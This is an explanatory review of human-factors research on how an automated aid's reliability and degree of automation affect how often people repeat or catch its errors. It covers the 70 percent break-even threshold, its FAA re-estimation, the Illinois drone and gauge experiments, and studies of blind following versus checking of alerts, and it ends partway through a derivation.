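# How an aid's reliability and degree of automation change the rate at which people repeat or miss its errors

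## Aids, their failures and the human errors that follow

An automated aid is a device or program that does part of a task while a person stays responsible for the result. Examples include cockpit systems that warn of nearby aircraft and prescribing software that flags dangerous doses. All such aids are sometimes wrong, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long measured how often people catch an aid's mistakes and how often they repeat them. Both rates may depend on how often the aid is right and how much of the task it takes over.

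For example, an operator in a chemical plant's control room might use a diagnostic aid that monitors the sensors, raises an alert when something looks wrong and names the probable fault. One night the aid reports a leaking valve in a cooling line, but the valve is sound and a flow sensor has drifted. The operator shuts the line, and a healthy part of the plant loses its cooling. Acting on wrong advice or a false alert is called a commission error. A week later a valve does leak, but the aid raises no alert. The operator could have seen the flow falling on a nearby display, but does nothing. Failing to act because the aid gave no alert is called an omission error.

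Researchers often attribute both errors to automation bias. Mosier and colleagues define this bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (reproduced in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). The definition includes a cause, which is that the operator takes a shortcut instead of examining the evidence. A count of errors does not establish that cause, because an operator can examine the evidence carefully and still reach the aid's wrong conclusion. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

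### How often the aid is right, and how often its alerts are

Suppose the control-room aid judges 10,000 sets of readings, and a real fault is present in 100 of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alerts | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Aid stays silent | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

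Aid reliability (r) is the share of all cases, both alerts and silences, in which the aid is right. Here that is 95 hits plus 9,405 correct rejections out of 10,000, or 95 percent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, here 95 out of 590, or 16 percent. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct, here 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95 percent.

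When only 100 of 10,000 readings are faults, an aid that is right 95 percent of the time on both faults and normal readings will raise 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones. An operator whose manual states 95 percent reliability will therefore find that about five alerts in six are false. An aid that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would be right in 99 percent of these cases.

Designers usually choose to accept false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they set alarm thresholds very low so that few critical events are missed, and that most of the alarms are false as a result. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites hospital studies in which 80 to 99 percent of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. A clinically insignificant alarm may still be correct, so the share of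 alarms that are correct (the PPV) could be somewhat higher than that range suggests. Staff who hear such alarms all day respond to them slowly or switch them off.

PPV matters for commission errors, which follow an alert, and NPV matters for omission errors, which occur when the aid gives no alert. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses "reliance" to mean the tendency to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. An operator can rely on an aid in this sense while ignoring most of its alerts, and with the numbers above that would be fairly sensible.

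Many aids are not alarms. A program that always names one of several diagnoses is never silent, so its reliability is the share of cases in which it names the right one.

### How much of the task the aid does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work an aid can do into four classes, which later researchers treat as stages. In information acquisition, the aid gathers or filters what the person sees. In information analysis, it combines that material into an assessment. Action selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means doing it.

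Health care has examples of each kind of automation. A monitor that calls attention to abnormal symptoms supports information acquisition. A program that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis supports information analysis. If it also recommends a treatment, it supports action selection. An automated infusion pump carries out the action by delivering the drug. The scheme is still in use for AI systems. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 scoping review, applies it to software that compiles a patient's medication list, finds discrepancies and helps to resolve them.

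Parasuraman and colleagues describe automation at each stage as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. In action selection, an aid at a low level would list options for the person to choose from. At a higher level, it picks an option and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. The levels at different stages are largely independent. For example, a physician may choose a treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and have an aid choose the treatment automatically.

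Degree of automation ranks aids by how much they do, combining stage and level. One aid ranks above another if it has a higher level at the same stage, or if it works at a later stage with at least as high a level. A later-stage aid usually does the earlier work as well. For example, a program that recommends a treatment has normally made a diagnosis first.

The ranking has a gap in it, which an aircraft collision-avoidance aid shows well. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, laid out four versions:

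| | Assessing the situation (early stage) | Deciding what to do (late stage) |
|---|---|---|
| High level | Show only the aircraft most likely to be a threat | Make the decision, and sometimes execute it |
| Low level | Show all nearby aircraft | Offer possible courses, such as "climb or turn left" |

The aid that makes the decision has the highest degree of automation of the four, and the one that shows all nearby traffic has the lowest. The other two can't be ranked against each other, because the aid that picks out a single threatening aircraft has the higher level, while the aid that offers two possible manoeuvres has the later stage. Ranking them would require knowing how many steps of level a step of stage is worth, and nobody has a scale that gives this. Degree of automation can put aids in order but can't measure how far apart they are, so it makes no sense to call one aid twice as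 automated as another.

The ranking also doesn't account for reliability. A simple alerting device can be nearly perfect and an autonomous pump can be badly programmed, so an experimenter can in principle vary reliability and degree of automation separately.

### Joint accuracy and the error rate behind it

Four quantities describe how a person and an aid do together. Reliability r is one. The conditional error rate h is the probability that the person errs, given that the aid has erred. The letter e stands for the probability that the person errs although the aid is right, and m for the person's accuracy with no aid at all. The first three give the accuracy of the pair:

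joint accuracy = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)(1 − h)

The left-hand term covers cases in which the aid and the person are both right, and the right-hand term covers those in which the aid is wrong but the person is still right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues that provides real values for e and h. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong, so e was about 0.20 and h about 0.80. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so e was about 0.18 and h about 0.55.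 With r at 0.70, as in those 40 cases, the identity gives a joint accuracy of about 62 percent for the inexperienced readers and 71 percent for the very experienced. Roughly four-fifths of that difference comes from the cases with wrong suggestions.

Joint accuracy and h can also rise together, which is the main reason to distinguish them. The next table compares three invented aids across 1,000 cases.

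| | Aid that diagnoses | Aid that also recommends an action | More reliable diagnostic aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability r | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Human error when the aid is right, e | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Human error when the aid is wrong, h | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Errors while the aid is right | 90 | 36 | 98 |
| Errors while the aid is wrong | 30 | 60 | 16 |
| Joint accuracy | 88.0% | 90.4% | 88.6% |

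Adding a recommendation doubles h, so the number of aid failures that get past the person rises from 30 to 60. The pair is still more accurate overall, because the person makes many fewer errors on the 900 cases that the aid gets right. Raising reliability increases h from 0.30 to 0.80, yet fewer failures get through because the aid fails only 20 times. Whether a higher h is harmful depends on how many failures it applies to and how serious each one is. A manager who looks only at the bottom row would choose the recommending aid, which would be a poor choice if the 60 errors were deaths and the 36 were delays.

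Whether the aid is worth having depends on unaided accuracy, m. Setting joint accuracy equal to m and solving for r gives the break-even reliability, (m + h − 1)/(h − e), at which people are equally accurate with and without the aid. When m is 0.85, the diagnostic aid in the left-hand column breaks even at 75 percent reliability and the recommending aid at about 80 percent. The often-quoted figure of 70 percent is an estimate of this break-even point across many experiments.

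The formula treats h and e as fixed while r changes, but they may well change too. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) gave the same identity in terms of failures in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, for a radiologist using a program that marks suspicious features on the film to look for breast cancer. They warned that a change in the program's failure rate may change how much radiologists depend on it, and so change h. They also thought the effect might be weak in screening, where cancers are so rare that radiologists may never notice that the program has improved.

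Strigini and colleagues also warn against assuming that h equals 1 − m, because they saw no evidence that a person given wrong advice simply falls back on unaided performance. A wrong suggestion can mislead, and a reader who has come to distrust the program may ignore it or find it a distraction. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent compared with a control condition without support, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6 percent. Wrong advice was therefore a good deal worse than no advice in that task. Participants made more omission than commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions.

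Without such a control, a high h can mislead, because the cases the aid gets wrong may also be the ones people find hard. Strigini and colleagues gave an example with two kinds of film. On easy films, the program fails 7 percent of the time, and the reader misses the cancer in 18 percent of cases when the program fails and 14 percent when it succeeds. On difficult films, the program fails 41 percent of the time, and the reader misses the cancer in 90 percent of cases when the program fails and 40 percent when it succeeds. If one film in ten is difficult, pooling the two kinds gives an h of about 46 percent and an e of about 16 percent. Part of that gap comes from the mix of films rather than the program's influence on the reader, since difficult films make up about 39 percent of the program's failures and only 7 percent of its successes.

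In the same illustration, a tenfold cut in the program's failures on easy films lowers the overall rate of missed cancers from 18.9 to 18.7 percent. The same cut on difficult films lowers it to 17.1 percent, even though those films are much rarer.

Pooling false alarms and missed faults causes a similar problem. The control-room aid made 500 errors: 495 false alarms and five missed faults. Suppose the operator acts on 99 of the false alarms and overlooks four of the missed faults. The overall h is then 103 out of 500, or about 21 percent, even though the omission rate is 80 percent.

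### When the aid is gone

Joint accuracy and h both describe a person who still has the aid. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task alone after the aid stops working. The natural baseline is m, the accuracy of people who never had the aid or of the same people before they got it.

The three outcomes are easy to confuse because "automation failure" can mean a wrong output or a breakdown. In the talk for NASA, Wickens used "out of the loop unfamiliarity" to cover several difficulties: failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and losing manual skill, as when people who rely on calculators forget how to do long division. These difficulties call for different abilities. If the control-room aid names the wrong valve, the operator has to suspect a screen that looks normal, whereas if the screen goes blank, the aid's failure is obvious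 but the operator has to find the fault without help. A skilled operator who never checks the aid would have a high h but might do very well after a breakdown, while one who checks everything but has not diagnosed a fault alone for years could have a low h and do badly after a breakdown.

Routine performance is how well the person and aid do together while the aid works correctly. In a task scored by accuracy, it equals 1 − e, and nearly every trial contributes to it, whereas only the trials on which the aid errs contribute to h. With an aid that is 95 percent reliable, a 40-trial session contains two such trials per participant, so estimates of h are often much less precise than estimates of routine performance. The lumberjack effect is the researchers' name for the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Testing this claim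 also requires specifying whether the aid gave a wrong answer or stopped giving answers.

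## The 70 percent reliability threshold and its re-estimation

The often-quoted rule that an aid must be right at least 70 percent of the time to be worth having comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled earlier experiments. The rule concerns diagnostic aids, which judge whether something is wrong and leave the response to the person.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) later repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Separation Management*, where they list the four conditions that Wickens and Dixon set for including an experiment. Participants had to have access to all the raw data that the aid used, so that they could in principle do the task without it. The experiment had to compare an imperfect aid with no aid. The published account had to give enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.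 Finally, participants had to know that the aid could fail, because they had encountered its errors in training or the experimenters had warned them.

These conditions limit the 70 percent threshold to people who have been warned that the aid can fail and are able to check it. The first condition excludes aids that detect things people can't see for themselves, and the last excludes people who believe an aid is perfect and then encounter its first failure.

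Wickens and Dixon found 35 comparisons that met the conditions. They gave each one an impact score, which was 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. A few comparisons from experiments that tested several reliabilities scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did significantly worse with an 80 percent reliable aid than with no aid, and significantly worse again with a 60 percent reliable aid, the first comparison scored −1 and the second −2.

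They then fitted a straight line predicting the scores from reliability. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below 0.70, an aid was more likely to lower performance than to raise it. The interval expresses uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero, not the range of break-even points across individual tasks.

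Accounts differ on how many studies supplied the 35 comparisons. The paper's abstract gives 20, Rein and colleagues give 16, and Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, give 22 and a slightly narrower interval of 65 to 75 percent. The FAA count of 16 is also inconsistent, since Rein and colleagues kept nine of the studies and name eight that they dropped, which makes 17. Some may have counted papers and others separate experiments. The discrepancy doesn't affect the crossing, because the line was fitted to the comparisons, not the studies.

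### Effect sizes in place of significance scores

An impact score depends on how many people took part as well as on how much the aid helped. With enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant and scores 1, while a large difference in a small experiment can score 0. In Rein and colleagues' data, an aid that improved detection by 0.43 standard deviations would score 1, and another that worsened performance by 1.01 standard deviations would score 0.

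Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise a related practice in a synthesis of research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. That synthesis used statistical significance both to score published effects and to select them, and such selection exaggerates effects. The criticism applies only partly to Wickens and Dixon, because they kept their nonsignificant comparisons, but their scores still discarded the size of each effect.

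Rein and colleagues redid the work because the FAA was considering whether to show the predictions of its Conflict Probe software to more of its air traffic controllers. The software predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come too close together. Controllers generally thought it raised too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues wanted to set a minimum accuracy for the program. They kept the four inclusion conditions but replaced the impact scores with Cohen's d, which is mean performance with the aid minus mean performance without it, divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means the aid helped. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

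Measuring effect sizes meant dropping some of the earlier studies. Four had no unaided condition close enough to the aided ones. Three compared the unaided condition only with an average over several reliabilities, so nobody could tell how well people did at any one of them. Another gave too few numbers to calculate d. Rein and colleagues added three studies to the nine that remained, two of them published after 2007. They also entered every measure separately, such as speed and accuracy, where Wickens and Dixon had sometimes averaged. This gave them 34 effect sizes from 12 studies, and the best-fitting line was:

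d = 7.11r − 4.64

The effect size d is zero at a reliability of 4.64/7.11, or 0.65. An extra ten percentage points of reliability goes with an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations. The new estimate is close to the earlier 0.70, but reliability accounted for only 24 percent of the variance in effect sizes.

Rein and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the crossing. They drew a million samples of 34 effect sizes from their data, with replacement, and fitted a line to each. The 95 percent interval for the crossing ran from 0.39 to 0.72. This interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats the effect sizes as independent when many of them come from the same participants. If one resampled whole studies instead, about one sample in nine would contain neither of the two studies in which an aid did any harm.

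A selection of the effect sizes, ordered by reliability, shows how much else was going on:

| Task and participants | Aid reliability | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a target while monitoring a gauge, students | 60% | −2.37 to 0.37 |
| Operating a drone, pilots and students | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | 0.07 |
| Artificial visual search | 67% | 2.89 and 3.23 |
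| Operating a drone, pilots and students | 80% | −0.33 and −0.02 |
| Artificial detection task, students | 95% | 0.43 and 0.50 |
| Artificial visual search, students | 95% | 5.78 and 6.46 |

Aids that were right about two-thirds of the time helped greatly in one search task, made no difference to air traffic controllers and moderately worsened drone operators' performance. At 95 percent reliability, the benefit was more than ten times as large in one task as in another.

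The two effects in the bottom row influenced the line most. Both come from an experiment by St. John and Manes (2002) in which students searched an artificial display with no other task. When Rein and colleagues removed them, the correlation between reliability and benefit fell from 0.49 to a barely significant 0.36, and the crossing moved to 0.62.

### Hit rate, PPV and what counts as a case

Rein and colleagues also tested whether other measures predicted the benefit better than overall reliability. Neither the aid's hit rate (the share of real events it flags) nor its positive predictive value (PPV) was reliably related to the benefit, with correlations of 0.18 for both. The false alarm rate had a marginal negative relation, which reversed when they removed four extreme points.

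These results don't show that false alarms are harmless, because with 30 effect sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to reach significance. Hit rate and PPV also tend to move in opposite directions when a designer changes the alarm threshold. One of the experiments compared an aid that caught every failure and had a PPV of 56 percent to one that caught a fifth of the failures and had a PPV of 100 percent. Both were 60 percent reliable, but hit rate and PPV would rank them in opposite orders.

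Reliability is hard to calculate in many tasks because it includes the times an aid correctly stays silent, and nobody can say how many of those there were. If a drone's gauges read normal for ten minutes and the alarm stays quiet, that could count as one correct silence or as six hundred, one for each second.

Whether an aid exceeds the 70 percent threshold can depend on how reliability is defined. FAA engineers tested one aid, Conflict Probe, on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, counting every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The best version of the program was right in 96.4 percent of these cases. But most of the pairs would never have worried a controller, so Rein and colleagues recalculated the figure without counting the cases where the program correctly gave no alert. The best version then scored 19.2 percent.

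The experiments behind the threshold varied in the same way. Some counted no correct silences, while in others correct silences made up as much as 95 percent of the cases. The values 0.65 and 0.70 therefore average over different meanings of reliability, so an engineer can't be sure that a product's stated reliability is comparable with them.

### The experiments in which an aid was worse than none

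Only two of the 12 studies contained negative effects, nine in total, of which four were statistically significant. Both studies used similar tasks and came from the University of Illinois research group to which Wickens and Dixon belonged. Rein and colleagues noted that the other ten studies alone could not be used to interpolate a reliability level at which the effect crosses zero.

Without these two studies, the remaining 24 effect sizes give a slope of about 2.9 instead of 7.1. The line then reaches zero at about 30 percent reliability, far below the least reliable aid tested in the remaining studies. Leaving out the two large effects from the search experiment as well makes the slope negative. The evidence for a threshold anywhere near 70 percent therefore depends on the results from the Illinois laboratory.

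The earlier of the two studies is Dixon and Wickens (2006), *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*. Participants flew a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures. The gauges had green and red zones and were easy to read. An auditory alert that was either 80 or 64 percent reliable helped participants monitor them. All six effects in the FAA table are negative, and they are larger at 64 percent reliability.

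A companion experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, shows where such losses come from. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave 39 student pilots much the same task and tracked their eye movements. One group had no alert, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Failures occurred either while the pilot was only steering or while the pilot was also inspecting a target.

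| | No alert | Perfect alert | 60%, mostly false alarms | 60%, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

When workload was low, a 60 percent reliable alert was clearly worth having, since it cut response times by more than half without reducing detection. When workload was high, the same alert was much worse than no alert. The break-even reliability must therefore have been below 60 percent at low workload and above 60 percent at high workload. Wickens and Dixon similarly concluded from their pooled data that reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high.

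Eye movements help explain the losses. After an alert during busy periods, pilots with the perfect or the miss-prone version looked at the gauges within about four seconds. Pilots with the version prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, then spent several more checking that the alert was true. They did not respond to some true alerts. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people learn to ignore real alarms after false ones. In the joint-accuracy identity, it contributes to e, the errors people make when the aid is right.

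While steering, pilots with the miss-prone version of the aid spent 18.6 percent of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13.0 percent for pilots who had no alert. They watched the gauges more closely to catch failures the aid might miss, but this didn't improve their detection of failures.

The largest negative effects come from the second of the two Illinois studies, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), which appeared first as a technical report and the following year in a journal. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while they monitored a single gauge. The experimenters deliberately made the gauge hard to read by having participants work out its value from two moving parts and compare it with a permitted range that changed on every trial. The main experiment had 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the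 system failed in half of them.

One group again worked unaided, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right on 60 percent of trials. One of the unreliable alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

With the alarm prone to false alarms, participants took 1.91 seconds on average to report a failure, against 0.82 seconds without an aid. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a sensitivity (the signal-detection measure d′) of 2.04, compared with 3.03 for the unaided group. Participants with the miss-prone alarm had a response time of 0.88 seconds and a sensitivity of 2.61, neither significantly different from the unaided group. On average, the two unreliable alarms also made people worse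 at tracking the target, even when no alarm was sounding.

These participants did badly even though they usually rejected the aid's errors. They agreed with only 35 percent of one alarm's false alarms (h = 0.35) and 5 percent of the other's misses (h = 0.05), whereas someone who followed the aid blindly would have had an h of 1. Much of the loss in performance came from the checking that kept h low, which took time and attention away from the tracking task.

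### Why the break-even point moves with the task

The joint-accuracy identity allows all of these results to be right at once. Collecting the terms that contain r turns it into a straight line:

joint accuracy = (1 − h) + r(h − e)

With an aid that is always wrong, people are right with probability 1 − h. Raising reliability from zero to one adds h − e in total. The line reaches unaided accuracy m at the familiar break-even point, r*:

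r* = (m − 1 + h)/(h − e)

The result lies between 0 and 1 when e is smaller than 1 − m and h is larger, meaning that people err less often than they would unaided when the aid is right, and more often when it is wrong. If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, the aid can't lower accuracy however unreliable it is. Even a perfectly reliable aid can't raise accuracy if people do no better with its right answers than they would unaided.

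The following table gives the break-even point for three levels of unaided accuracy and three values of h, with e fixed at 0.02.

| Unaided accuracy, m | h = 0.30 | h = 0.60 | h = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Aid always helps | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the middle column, people repeat 60 percent of the aid's errors. At that rate, people who are right 60 percent of the time unaided break even with an aid that is right 34 percent of the time, while people who are right 95 percent of the time unaided need an aid that is right 95 percent of the time. The published threshold is close to the central cell, so it could have come from a set of experiments in which unaided people were right about four times in five, and a different set would have produced a different threshold.

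In the simplest case, a person always follows the aid, so h is 1, e is 0, and the formula reduces to r* = m. The aid then has to be as accurate as the person it replaces. A less accurate aid is enough for someone who catches some of its errors and makes none of their own when it is right.

The formula may also explain why the student experiment with the awkward gauge had such poor results. A sensitivity of 3.03 corresponds to about 93 percent correct if participants had no bias towards reporting or ignoring failures. Participants disagreed with the perfect alarm on about 5 percent of trials, so e was about 0.05. With these values and an h of 0.35, the formula gives a break-even point of roughly 95 percent, so a 60 percent reliable alarm could not have improved accuracy in that task. Even the perfect alarm produced no significant gain in sensitivity, though it halved response times.

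Rein and colleagues applied similar reasoning to air traffic control. Most participants in the 12 studies were not experts in the task, and many performed so poorly unaided that almost any aid could help. Experienced controllers already perform well, so an aid that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time might still hinder them. This is plausible, but the one experiment with certified controllers doing air traffic control gives it little support. The aid made almost no difference at 67 percent reliability (d = 0.07) and gave a moderate benefit at 75 percent (d = 0.49). Perhaps the simulated traffic was hard enough to lower even the controllers' unaided performance.

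Besides changing accuracy on the aided task, an aid may save time, free attention for other work, or take attention away. The meta-analysis mixes effects on speed, accuracy and other tasks, each of which has its own break-even point. In the gauge experiment, the same miss-prone alarm had an effect of −1.01 on one measure and 0.37 on another.

### Whether people keep depending on an aid below the threshold

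Both analyses compare performance with an aid to performance without one. Neither measures h, and a crossing at 70 percent does not show how often people repeat the aid's errors at, above or below that level. The study of checking behaviour has also produced a figure of about 70 percent, but it concerns whether people look at the evidence, not whether the aid is worth having.

Someone who could ignore a poor aid without any loss of performance would never do worse with it than without it. So if people fall below their unaided level, either they keep following advice they would do better to ignore, or the aid impairs their performance even when they distrust it.

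Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, favour the first explanation. They write that people may continue to depend on a diagnostic aid after its reliability falls below about 75 percent, even when they would perform better by ignoring it. They cite Wickens and Dixon and a 2003 experiment by Maltz and Shinar in which people searched for targets with the help of cues. They make this suggestion in their introduction, and their own experiments could not test it because none included an unaided group.

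Those experiments do show that reliability alone is a poor guide to performance. Student pilots performed a tracking task while they watched a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The alerts were right 75 percent of the time in both experiments, but misses and false alarms were equally common in the first, while the second had four false alarms for every miss. Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts was 1.89 in the first experiment and 3.38 in the second, and they also tracked better in the second. Here the aid more prone to false alarms was better, the reverse of the result with the awkward gauge. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. They suggested that slower responses gave pilots more time to see how a conflict would develop, and they warned against extending the result to systems in which most alerts are false.

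The Illinois experiments point mainly to the second explanation. When alarms were right 60 percent of the time, participants overruled most of the errors, but doing so slowed them down and took up their attention. They still agreed with 35 percent of the false alarms, which shows some dependence and accounts for most of their mistakes about the gauge. But blind trust was not the main problem in the experiments that produced the 70 percent threshold, so a designer would be wrong to read the threshold as a warning against it.

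Distrust can also keep people from benefiting fully from a good aid. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with help from an aid whose sensitivity was 3. This corresponds to about 93 percent correct if the aid has no bias, well above the 70 percent threshold. The aid also gave an estimate of its own certainty. Participants still gained far less from it than they could have, performing close to the least efficient of several mathematical models of how two sources of judgement might combine. Pairs of people working together used each other's judgements much better than participants used the aid's.

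### A test with an alarm just below 70 percent

Onnasch and colleagues tested the threshold directly. They pointed out that earlier experiments had tended to compare extreme reliabilities, and they chose levels on both sides of 70 percent. In three ten-minute blocks, sixty-five engineering students simultaneously kept a cursor on target, managed fuel tanks and watched four engine gauges for malfunctions. One group monitored the gauges unaided. The other four groups had an alarm that flagged 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent of the malfunctions and never sounded falsely.

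These percentages are hit rates. Counting the times the alarm was correctly silent would raise its reliability, so the least reliable alarm falls below 70 percent only when reliability is measured by hit rate alone. Some of the studies behind the original threshold also measured it that way, so the comparison is reasonable.

The unaided group detected 73.2 percent of malfunctions. The group with the least reliable alarm detected 90.7 percent, counting both those the alarm flagged and those participants found themselves. This group also did no worse than the unaided group on the other tasks, although Onnasch and colleagues had predicted that it would because watching for the alarm's omissions would use up its attention. Its tracking started out better than the other groups' but got worse over the half hour while theirs improved, and it ended level with them.

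The eye-tracking data fitted the threshold better. By the last block, participants with the 68.75 percent alarm were looking at the gauges about as much as participants with no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues took this as support for a cut-off near 70 percent, because the alarm no longer saved attention. This is a generous reading, since the alarm still raised detection by 17 percentage points without measurably harming performance on the other tasks. By the original criterion, which compared performance with and without the aid, the alarm was well worth having. Onnasch and colleagues did warn that such close monitoring might be hard to keep up for longer than half an hour.

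Their detection rates also give a rough value of h for omissions. If participants dealt with every malfunction that the alarm flagged, then the alarm also missed every malfunction that they missed. The last column below is the share of malfunctions that participants missed divided by the share that the alarm missed. These values are upper limits, because participants may have failed to respond to some alarms.

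| Malfunctions flagged by the alarm | Malfunctions detected by person and alarm together | Alarm's misses that the person also missed |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 30% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 30% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 54% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 67% |

People with the two least reliable alarms overlooked about 30 percent of the malfunctions the alarm missed, close to the unaided group's 27 percent. They seem to have monitored the gauges much as they would have without an alarm and treated its detections as extra help. People with the most reliable alarm overlooked about two-thirds of what it missed, but together with the alarm they detected the most malfunctions. The two-thirds estimate is imprecise because that alarm missed only three malfunctions per participant, or 39 in all.

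## How often people follow an aid without checking it

When participants in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues overlooked a malfunction that the alarm had missed, they may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and seen nothing wrong. A designer needs to know which happened, because making the gauges clearer would help only people who look at them.

With an aid that gives yes-or-no answers, h has two parts. Let b be the share of the aid's errors that a person follows blindly, c the share they check, and q the probability that they get a checked case wrong. Then:

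h = b + cq

In the remaining cases the person overrules the aid without checking and happens to be right. Cross-checking gives people a chance to catch an error, but in a life-support simulation described later some people checked and still erred. Someone who follows a false alert without checking it has committed the error, so h can't be lower than b.

Few studies directly report b, the share of false alerts that people follow without checking. But people usually can't tell a false alert from a true one until they check, so the share of all alerts that they follow without checking is a fair estimate of b.

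### Blind following and checking across 22 studies

Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and had an imperfect yes-or-no aid for one of them. Schuler separated blind following from cross-checking, and used a third category, agreement, when a study didn't record whether participants had looked at the evidence. Agreement is hard to interpret, since people who can always see the evidence will agree more with a better aid just because it is right more often.

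Schuler fitted multilevel models, which estimate a line across all the results while accounting for the similarity between results from the same paper. Schuler used PPV to predict responses to alerts and NPV to predict responses to silences.

| Response | Papers | Data points | Average rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert followed blindly | 12 | 93 | 44% | 0.74 |
| Alert checked | 3 | 21 | 59% | −0.52 |
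| Agreement with alert | 3 | 15 | 74% | 0.81 |
| Silence followed blindly | 9 | 82 | 60% | 0.89 |
| Silence checked | 2 | 20 | 35% | −0.90 |
| Agreement with silence | 1 | 4 | 84% | not estimated |

A slope of 0.74 means that when PPV is ten percentage points higher, people blindly follow about 7.4 percentage points more of the alerts. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022), an earlier analysis of eight papers, found slopes of 0.82 for alerts and 0.89 for silences, so these estimates changed little as the set of papers grew. The checking slopes are much less certain because they come from three papers for alerts and two for silences.

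People follow alerts blindly more often than they check them once the PPV exceeds about 70 percent. The same happens with silences once the NPV exceeds about 60 percent. These thresholds are for behaviour, unlike the 70 percent threshold for performance, and they refer to PPV and NPV, not overall reliability.

Schuler nevertheless connects the two figures and concludes that people check when they should. At one point Schuler writes that people "blindly follow automation when the costs of automation outweigh the benefits" and check otherwise, which seems to be reversed. According to the dissertation, costs outweigh benefits below 70 percent, where checking is more common, and the chapter's conclusion states the relationship correctly. Even with the sentence corrected, the two figures may match by coincidence. Nine of the 12 papers behind the blind-following line for alerts supplied no checking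 rates, so the crossing is largely a comparison of different experiments.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Checking takes time and attention, so it is not always sensible. Schuler sets out a rule from a 2024 working paper by X. Jessie Yang that compares the three things a person can do after an alert. The rule assigns a value to a hit (acting on a true alert) and to a correct rejection (doing nothing after a false one), and a cost to a miss and to a false alarm. C is the cost of checking, and a check always reveals the truth. The expected payoffs are:

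- Check: PPV × hit + (1 − PPV) × correct rejection − C
- Follow blindly: PPV × hit − (1 − PPV) × false alarm
- Ignore: (1 − PPV) × correct rejection − PPV × miss

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − PPV) × (correct rejection + false alarm) − C. Checking therefore beats blind following when:

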